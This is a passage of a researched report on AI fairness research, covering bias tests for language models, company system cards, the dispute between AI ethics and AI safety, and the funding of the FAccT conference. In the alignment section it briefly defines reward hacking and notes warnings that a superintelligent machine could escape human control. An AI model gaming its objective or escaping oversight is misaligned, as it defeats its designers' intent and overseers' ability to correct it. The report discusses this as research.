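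Some researchers have therefore changed the language instead of the name. One well-known set of tests rewrites questions from standard American English into African American English and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Anthis and colleagues object that this is too simple, because a person from another group would differ in more than grammar. They also point out that models perform worse in languages with little text online, and that speakers of those languages may find it harder to improve a bad answer by rephrasing the request.

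In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can show a prejudice against a dialect that tests using names or racial labels do not detect. They showed models passages in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training on human preferences had made the models say more positive things about black people when race was mentioned openly, but it had not removed the prejudice against the dialect. A model that shows little bias in a name test may therefore still treat the people who usually have those names worse.

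### When a model should treat groups differently

All the tests described so far treat a difference between groups as a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models, found that 32 make this assumption, and argued that it leads to false answers. For example, Claude said that the US military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

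They built eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of the questions. Four tests concern facts, such as religion in different countries, who works in which occupation, and when US law allows different treatment. One legal question is whether a shop that bans all headwear may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because the shop has to make reasonable allowance for religion. The other four tests concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

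Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among the questions that call for a distinction. Contextual awareness checks whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none)

Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly picks one out in 200 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. Guessing would give one third on both.

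The team tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on BBQ and on the Anthropic test, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was overrepresented when told to be fair.

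The factual tests are the stronger half of the evidence because a wrong answer to them is wrong whatever one thinks about fairness. Scores on the other tests depend on the values behind the answer key. To pass one of them, the model must support greater efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, and an opponent of affirmative action would score that answer differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests that match their own values instead of averaging all eight.

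Their results also support part of Anthis and colleagues' argument. An instruction to ignore sex suits a loan application but makes answers about the US military draft worse, because the draft applies only to men. When Wang's team encouraged models to notice differences, the models also drew more distinctions where they shouldn't have. The two teams disagree more about what to do next. Anthis and colleagues doubt that artificial questions can show whether a model is fair, and would rather study how people use it in each setting. Wang and colleagues concede that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model writes a recommendation letter, but their questions take few resources to run and exposed a fault that the older tests had missed.

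### What companies report

Companies publish a system card with a new model. It is similar to a model card but longer, and describes the model's abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on "bias and integrity" that covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic summarises the results in this area as similar to those of earlier models.

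OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both include a first-person fairness evaluation, which is the only test under bias in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI describes seven tests of GPT-5.6's abilities in biology, not counting those that an outside organisation ran. The number of tests is a crude measure of effort, and help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than a stereotyped story. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports automated tests of content safety, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, none of which compares demographic groups.

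A buyer cannot use these cards to compare Claude with ChatGPT on demographic bias, because the companies chose different tests. BBQ has also become much less useful for ranking models, because some were already close to a perfect score in 2024. It can still show that a new model has become worse, but it can hardly show that the model is better than a rival.

Political bias now gets at least as much attention. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". The company wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% in Anthropic's evaluation, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with 500 prompts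 of its own and said the industry had no agreed definition of political bias.

Fortune links this interest to the Trump administration's procurement rules, which make complaints about bias a business risk for companies that want federal contracts. The method is similar to the demographic comparison, but it compares political opinions instead of races or sexes. It also has the difficulty that Wang's team found, because treating two claims equally is a mistake if one of them is false.

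### What alignment researchers study

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It is the core of AI safety, which also includes other work to prevent serious accidents and misuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and wipe them out. In 2016, the same year as the FAT/ML principles, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical programme. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

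Roytburg and Miller place fairness research under "AI ethics". They write that safety researchers usually blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame institutions whose old inequalities the software reproduces. The hospital care programme fits both explanations. Predicting cost instead of need was a specification error, and the lower spending on equally ill black patients was an inequality. Choosing a better label to predict largely corrected the error but did not change the unequal spending.

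### The quarrel over priorities

Critics of safety research argue that work on an imagined superintelligence diverts limited talent, money and attention from people whom software already harms, many of them poor or from minorities. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, made a similar argument in *Wired* against the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made extinction risk one of its priorities. Critics can also point to harms that auditors can measure, such as the number of defendants wrongly flagged, while nobody can measure the harm done by a machine that does not exist. FAccT excludes work on purely hypothetical problems for a similar reason.

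Safety researchers reply that the work has to come before the evidence, because nobody could learn from an extinction. Many of them also deny that the risk is remote. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would cause extinction by default, which would kill the people fairness researchers want to protect along with everyone else. Some engineers also complain that ethics researchers' demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for anyone to know what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

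The scoping argument is weak against the research in this report, much of which consists of formulas that a programmer can apply in a few lines of code. It is stronger against the critics of those formulas, who often want to change a court or an employer instead. But a recommendation can be right even if an engineer cannot carry it out.

The distraction argument holds only if the two causes compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Public concern about one can therefore grow without reducing concern about the other. The two causes may still compete for research budgets and places on a company's safety team, which the experiments did not measure.

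### How separate are the two fields?

To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Classified by vocabulary, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 (9.5%) were mixed. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

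Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations were between people who work exclusively on one side, but their other figures make that hard to accept. Among the authors they counted, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. The 83.1% figure is also higher than the one for safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%). This suggests that it was calculated either by counting collaborations between two mixed authors as within one community, or by leaving mixed authors out.

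A different measure gives firmer evidence of separation. From a safety researcher, one can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-author links. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the gap is real but moderate. They also stress that the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics.

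Researchers in fairness and AI safety are also connected in ways other than co-authorship. Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later co-founded Anthropic, whose researchers ran the discrimination study of Claude 2.0. If Claude's preference for some groups came from overgeneralised training, then a fairness test detected an alignment failure. Roytburg and Miller complain that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglects bias and fairness, yet its long list of contributors includes Ed Felten, Arvind Narayanan and Deborah Raji.

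FAccT has also published alignment research, such as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them criticise and revise their own answers according to a written list of principles. For this project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the team trained a model on the resulting list. This model showed less bias on BBQ than a model trained on principles that Anthropic had written, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Ethics researchers often ask alignment researchers whose values a model should follow, and the project made that question part of the training method.

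Anthis and colleagues propose using such methods to enforce fairness in more settings than people could check by hand, though a model that supervises another may pass on its own blind spots. Roytburg and Miller want tests that require a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to satisfy a group-fairness criterion. They also suggest that auditors borrow interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, from safety research. Auditors could then look for the cause of a gap between groups. Outsiders such as Sweeney, Tschantz and Datta could not find that cause when they tested Google's advertising.

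## Who does the research, who pays for it, and how has that shaped its questions?

In its first four years, the conference published far more about fairness than about accountability or transparency. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified by hand the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021. They found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with accountability, 26% with transparency and 17% with long-term effects such as loss of trust. (A paper could count under several headings.)

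Most of the fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between groups, and few were about whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little about regulators or how to enforce rules. The 2016 principles had the same gap, since they relied on developers to report on themselves.

Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit. Together, these three account for at most 35 papers, fewer than half. But only 23 papers in the whole collection used original data. Relying on ready-made datasets favours some questions over others. A table with columns for sex and outcome works well for comparing error rates, but it can't show whether a refused applicant understood the decision or managed to appeal.

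Laufer and colleagues also used software to sort the papers by vocabulary and by citations, and found with both methods that fairness in machine learning was the dominant theme. A third method, which counted words with moral associations, was less reliable. Its results suggested a strong interest in loyalty, largely because the papers often contain the words "group" and "community". The hand classification is better evidence, but it covers an early period. Accountability was already becoming a more common topic by 2021, and in 2026 only a tenth of accepted papers focused mainly on system development and deployment.

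The team also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 answered. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but 3.11 for how reviewers' mixed backgrounds had affected the quality of reviews. They rated the intellectual merit of work on algorithms highly, but rated its effect on the world and its priority for the future below those of three other topics. Some complained that participants looked down on engineers, and others that the conference improved technologies it should have questioned. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds called themselves liberal and none called themselves conservative or libertarian.

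The survey is good evidence that these complaints exist, but its response rate of 6.5% makes it a poor guide to how common they are. People with a grievance may have been more willing to respond, and the mailing list did not include people whose papers the conference had always rejected.

For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES over the same four years. They checked whether each paper dealt with a concrete application or people's actual experience, and whether it considered and named the groups a system might harm. They concluded that most of the work was well intentioned but treated harm to marginalised groups superficially. This is a fair criticism of the literature as a whole but a less useful standard for a single paper, since a theorem may help defendants without mentioning them. Chouldechova's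 identity, for example, made it possible to work out how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates.

### Where the researchers work and where their subjects live

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the conference, collecting 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 or later, and recording where the authors worked. In 48.7% of the papers, the first author was in the United States. In the largest category, general methods for defining and improving fairness, the US share was 58.3% and China's was 1.3%. China's share was higher among papers on language models, at 17.2%.

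Shrestha and colleagues worry about the concentration in general methods because researchers in medicine, education and other areas take their definitions from that work. An assumption that suits one country could then spread to places where it makes no sense. This happened when researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which US agencies wrote for hiring, to an app for assessing mental health.

Their evidence that the general area supplies the others is weaker. They used software to group the papers by the wording of their abstracts, and papers on general fairness appeared in all four groups. But 81% of these papers were in a single group, or 90% when the team repeated the analysis with the software's default settings. Shared vocabulary also can't show who borrowed from whom.

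The typical paper in the collection had 9 citations, but the average was 93.5 because a few papers had thousands. The most cited, with 5,913, was the study of the hospital care programme by Obermeyer and colleagues. The typical US paper had 13 citations, fewer than the typical paper from Canada (21) or Britain (14). Among the 11 countries with enough papers to compare, those that produced more papers did not tend to have more citations per paper, although a test on so few countries could easily miss a moderate relationship.

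A citation count does not distinguish between papers that use a formula, attack it or list it as background, and it leaves out programmers who apply the formula through a toolkit without publishing. To measure influence directly, researchers would have to record which definition and dataset each applied paper used and trace where they came from. Shrestha and colleagues did not attempt this, and they acknowledge that citations may miss the adoption of methods and benchmarks.

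They also acknowledge that their databases favour English and journals from richer countries, so the real imbalance may be smaller. They report that Google had 18.6% of contributions to general fairness when they counted all authors, but 9.6% when they counted only first authors, and infer that companies often take part in research that universities lead. These percentages are probably shares among a short list of leading institutions, not among all of them. In the smallest category, one American and one British university together account for 100% of first-authored work, even though authors in China and Germany led a fifth of the papers. The drop between the two Google figures is still informative, but the figures don't show that Google produces a fifth of fairness research.

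In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues examined whom 128 papers from the 2018 to 2022 conferences had studied. The title borrows psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. All the participants came from Western countries in 84% of the papers, and from the United States alone in 63%. The exceptions were mostly papers whose authors had run their own interviews or surveys. Reusing old datasets therefore probably narrows the geography of the research as well as its questions. The Adult and COMPAS datasets, for example, contain only people in the United States.

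### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google's sponsorship

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that ever larger language models could harm marginalised people and questioned whether high scores on language tests meant that a model understood anything. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. When she left in December, Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

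In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the papers on model cards and on the history of test fairness. The company said she had broken its rules on confidential documents. At the time she was a programme co-chair of FAccT, which had accepted "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's published author list includes "Shmargaret Shmitchell", apparently a pseudonym for Mitchell.

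About a week later the conference suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, who handled sponsorship, said the executive committee had found Google's support contrary to the community's interests and the conference's strategic plan (VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*). He called it a pause while the organisers revised their policy (Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*). Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* describes it as a protest. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, remained a sponsor. That May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) published a joint statement condemning the dismissals and expressing concern about their own sponsorship from Google.

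If Google wanted to keep "Stochastic Parrots" from getting attention, it failed. The paper had 5,297 citations by 2026, the second-highest total in the collection that Shrestha and colleagues assembled. But open quarrels like this are unusual, and neither they nor counts of published papers can show how often employees drop a topic before they write anything. One respondent to the survey by Laufer and colleagues said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

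### What sponsors pay for

The conference commissioned a review of its policy from Solon Barocas, a founder of FAT/ML who works at Microsoft Research, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. The review acknowledges that Barocas had a conflict of interest. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, published the accounts for 2022:

| Source of income, 2022 | Amount |
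|---|---|
| Companies (DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon, Naver, LG, Twitter, Microsoft) | $260,000 |
| Foundations (Luminate, Sloan, MacArthur) | $105,000 |
| Registration fees | $187,000 |
| One-time gift from the ACM | $223,000 |
| Total | $775,000 |

Companies provided 71% of the conference's sponsorship and about a third of all its income. The organisers spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, and $80,000 on diversity scholarships and a keynote for community speakers. This $270,000 was about as much as the companies gave. Without company money, the conference would have had to raise its fees or help fewer people who could not afford to attend.

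Registration fees could not have covered the conference's basic costs. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the total for the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM fee at $386,500, but the items in their table add up to $336,500. Even by the lower figure, fees fell about $150,000 short.

They were concerned that sponsors could influence which questions researchers ask and how they present results. A sponsor could also gain respectability or an advantage in recruiting, drive away people who objected to it, or make demands that a conference dependent on its money could not refuse. In favor of sponsorship, they compared it to a tax on the companies that cause many of the problems the conference studies. They did not think foundation money was clearly purer, since many foundations get their money from fortunes made in the same industry and invest in its shares. A conference that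 relied on foundations would also compete for grants with campaign groups, which cannot take company money as easily.

In 2022 the steering committee voted on the proposed sponsors and rejected two, Google and Meta. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that the committee was punishing companies that had been in the news while accepting similar ones. Of the committee's 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, and seven of those ties were to Microsoft.

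The conference adopted some of their recommendations in October 2023. Under its amended by-laws, FAccT aims to take no more than 20% of its sponsorship from any one source (in 2022, four sponsors each gave slightly more). It can't appoint a company employee to the executive committee if one is already on it, and steering committee members must disclose their employers and funding. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and puts all contributions into a common fund. For $75,000, a sponsor gets its logo on display, eight free registrations and the contact details of participants who agree to share them.

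The policy omits two of the stronger recommendations, which were to bar committee members from voting on their own employer or its competitors and to set a quota for industry's share of the money. It also promises less openness than the by-laws, which say that the conference should post each sponsor's contribution online. Under the policy, the final budget will be shared only on the community's Slack, a private chat service.

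These rules make it hard for a company to buy a place on the programme. They do not cover salaries, research grants or access to data, which probably give companies more influence over what researchers study. Barocas and Hildebrandt had instructions to leave sponsored research out of their review. According to VentureBeat, an analysis of four prominent universities found that nearly 60% of the researchers had taken money from large technology companies.

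### The Pymetrics audit

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft used one paper to argue that this money had compromised the conference. The paper, published at FAccT in 2021 by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues, was an audit of software sold by Pymetrics. The software gave job applicants a set of tests and scored how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. Wilson and his colleagues reported that it satisfied the four-fifths rule.

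Pymetrics had paid Wilson's university for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson was on the conference's executive committee when the paper was accepted. The authors disclosed the funding and the audit's limits, but Young and colleagues point out that reviewers, who did not see the authors' names, may not have known of the relationship. They also object that the audit took its definition of fairness, the four-fifths rule, from the company. The rule is a narrow standard, and passing it can help an employer defend itself against applicants who claim discrimination.

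Their main reason for distrust comes from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that trials paid for by drug companies tend to favour the companies' products. The trials may be well run, but companies can choose which results to publish and how to interpret them. Young and colleagues doubted that anybody would have submitted the Pymetrics paper if the software had failed.

They also accused Pymetrics of using the paper's acceptance to advertise its software as independently audited. The advertisement they cite is dated May 2020, almost a year before the conference, so it can't prove that the company exploited FAccT's approval. But it shows that Pymetrics was presenting an audit it had paid for as the work of outsiders.

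The argument for such arrangements is that researchers often can't get the evidence any other way. Wilson's team could inspect source code that Pymetrics normally kept secret, while the outsiders who tested Google's advertising couldn't see Google's code. OpenAI's study of names used millions of private conversations. IBM and Microsoft built the toolkits that many auditors use. Some survey respondents also wanted the conference to find a way for good researchers in companies to contribute.

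This is a strong argument for giving auditors access, but not for letting the audited company set the terms. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the hospital algorithm's scores from a hospital that used it, and found a serious fault. They worked with the manufacturer only afterwards, and it confirmed the result on its own data. An audit would be more convincing if somebody other than the company paid for it and chose the tests, and if the company agreed in advance to let the auditors publish whatever they found.

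Young and colleagues asked the conference to help build a public register of research funding, recruit many more activists and make room for open conflict. FAccT had begun to require fuller funding disclosures by the time their paper appeared. Disclosure lets readers give a result less weight because of who funded it, but it doesn't reveal results that a company chose not to publish.

### Public grants in 2025 and 2026

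Little public money goes to conferences. Klaudia Jaźwińska reviewed the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences and found that the US National Science Foundation supported only five, typically with $15,000 to $25,000 each time, according to Barocas and Hildebrandt. The foundation matters much more as a source of research grants, and *Four Years of FAccT* acknowledges two of them. Grant funding can also mix public and company money. In 2019 the foundation and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI, to which each would contribute up to $10 million.

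In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities, giving work on diversity and misinformation as examples. Within about two months it had ended more than a thousand grants. A federal judge then ordered it to restore those held by University of California researchers. The White House proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept most of it. *Wired* also reported that the standards agency NIST had dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its AI Safety Institute.

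Only some of the cancelled grants involved algorithms. But a project that compares how software treats people of different races or sexes is easy to classify as work on diversity, so fairness researchers are at greater risk of losing grants than most computer scientists. If they lose public grants, they will find it harder to refuse company money.

### Metrics as choices that somebody must defend

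The sociologist Bilel Benbouzid argues that fairness research has changed what it means to be objective about numbers. Statisticians have traditionally tried to keep politics out of their measurements, and they treated bias as a deviation from the truth that better methods could reduce. Benbouzid explains in *L'équité dans la machine* (2022) that this approach fails when the recorded truth is the product of an unjust society, because deciding what to correct then requires a view of what a just result would be.

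Benbouzid finds such a view even in papers that look purely mathematical. When Hardt and colleagues preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity, they gave technical reasons, such as that it allows accurate predictions. But he thinks they were also taking a side in an old philosophical argument between equal chances and equal results.

Benbouzid argues that each attempt to improve on group fairness leaves more to human judgement. Individual fairness needs somebody to decide which people are similar. Counterfactual fairness needs a theory of how discrimination works, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann added that it also needs a theory of what sex or race is. Benbouzid concludes that no acceptable algorithm can be neutral, and that designers have to adopt a "reasonably partial" position and justify it openly.

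Benbouzid concedes that his diagram of the debate is not chronological. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2011, five years before the COMPAS dispute made group fairness famous. His reasoning still holds, because each definition requires the judgements he lists. But his conclusion leaves open who decides whether a justification is good enough. He reports one answer from legal scholars at Oxford, who want courts to decide. They want software to produce the statistics a judge needs and to warn of possible discrimination, but not to correct it automatically.

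He is less convincing when he writes that everyone at FAccT accepts that machines are not morally neutral and that computer scientists there take political positions. Some researchers want no political role. A Belgian professor who was an early contributor to the field told interviewers that computer scientists should concentrate on correcting distorted data and answering statistical questions, not political ones.

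### Why the mathematical projects get done

That interview comes from *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), in which Fahimi, Russo and colleagues asked why computer scientists keep producing formulas even though many of them agree that fairness is a social problem. In 2022 they interviewed ten senior computer scientists in six European countries who worked on fair AI, most of whom belonged to the same EU-funded project.

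Their explanation comes from Joan Fujimura's studies of cancer laboratories. Fujimura called a research problem "doable" when three things fit together: the experiment, the laboratory that carries it out, and the outside world that funds and judges the work. Making them fit takes planning, negotiation and paperwork, which sociologists call articulation work. Researchers tend to choose problems that need less of it.

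A laboratory needs few new resources to develop a fairness metric. It already employs programmers, it can download the data, and reviewers at computer science conferences know how to assess the result. One early researcher recalled that when he first searched the internet for "fair analytics", he found only a job fair. Another struggled for years to persuade colleagues that the subject belonged to computer science. Early researchers won their colleagues over partly by presenting discrimination as something they could measure in a dataset, and later researchers inherited that framing.

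Interviewing the people a system affects is harder to organise. Projects usually last three to five years, and the part that involves users tends to come at the end, when time is short. Professors also have to find work for the staff they already employ. One described projects as "just a funding tool". Another said she had to form a team from people who were "somehow given because they are there", which made it difficult to hire people with other backgrounds.

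Partners outside the university also limited the research. A bank would not pay to build and maintain several credit models that predicted default over different periods, so the researchers could not develop them. An insurer took an interest in fairness because it wanted to be ready for new laws and, if possible, to influence them. It did not necessarily think its existing models were unfair.

Some of the ten researchers tried social research on a small scale. One professor sent doctoral students to partner organisations for what he called short ethnographic studies. The students had no formal training and stayed for a few days, whereas ethnographers normally spend long periods with the people they study. Another researcher wanted to know what users thought of a system but asked his colleagues instead, to avoid having to recruit participants.

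Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten people, most of them from one project, who can't represent the field, and interviews record how people explain their choices afterwards. They also didn't interview social scientists, who may find interviews easy to arrange and working code hard to produce. The growth of qualitative work at FAccT suggests that such studies are quite doable for people with the training. But the explanation fits the early conference papers well, and it doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to injustice or in the pay of a company.

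Fahimi and colleagues want research proposals to include time and money for user studies from the start, and universities to reconsider which publications they reward. They also want social scientists to have a larger part in running projects. Otherwise, they warn, computer scientists, who have more money, may simply absorb the methods of other disciplines, as one professor did when he sent his students out as ethnographers for a few days.
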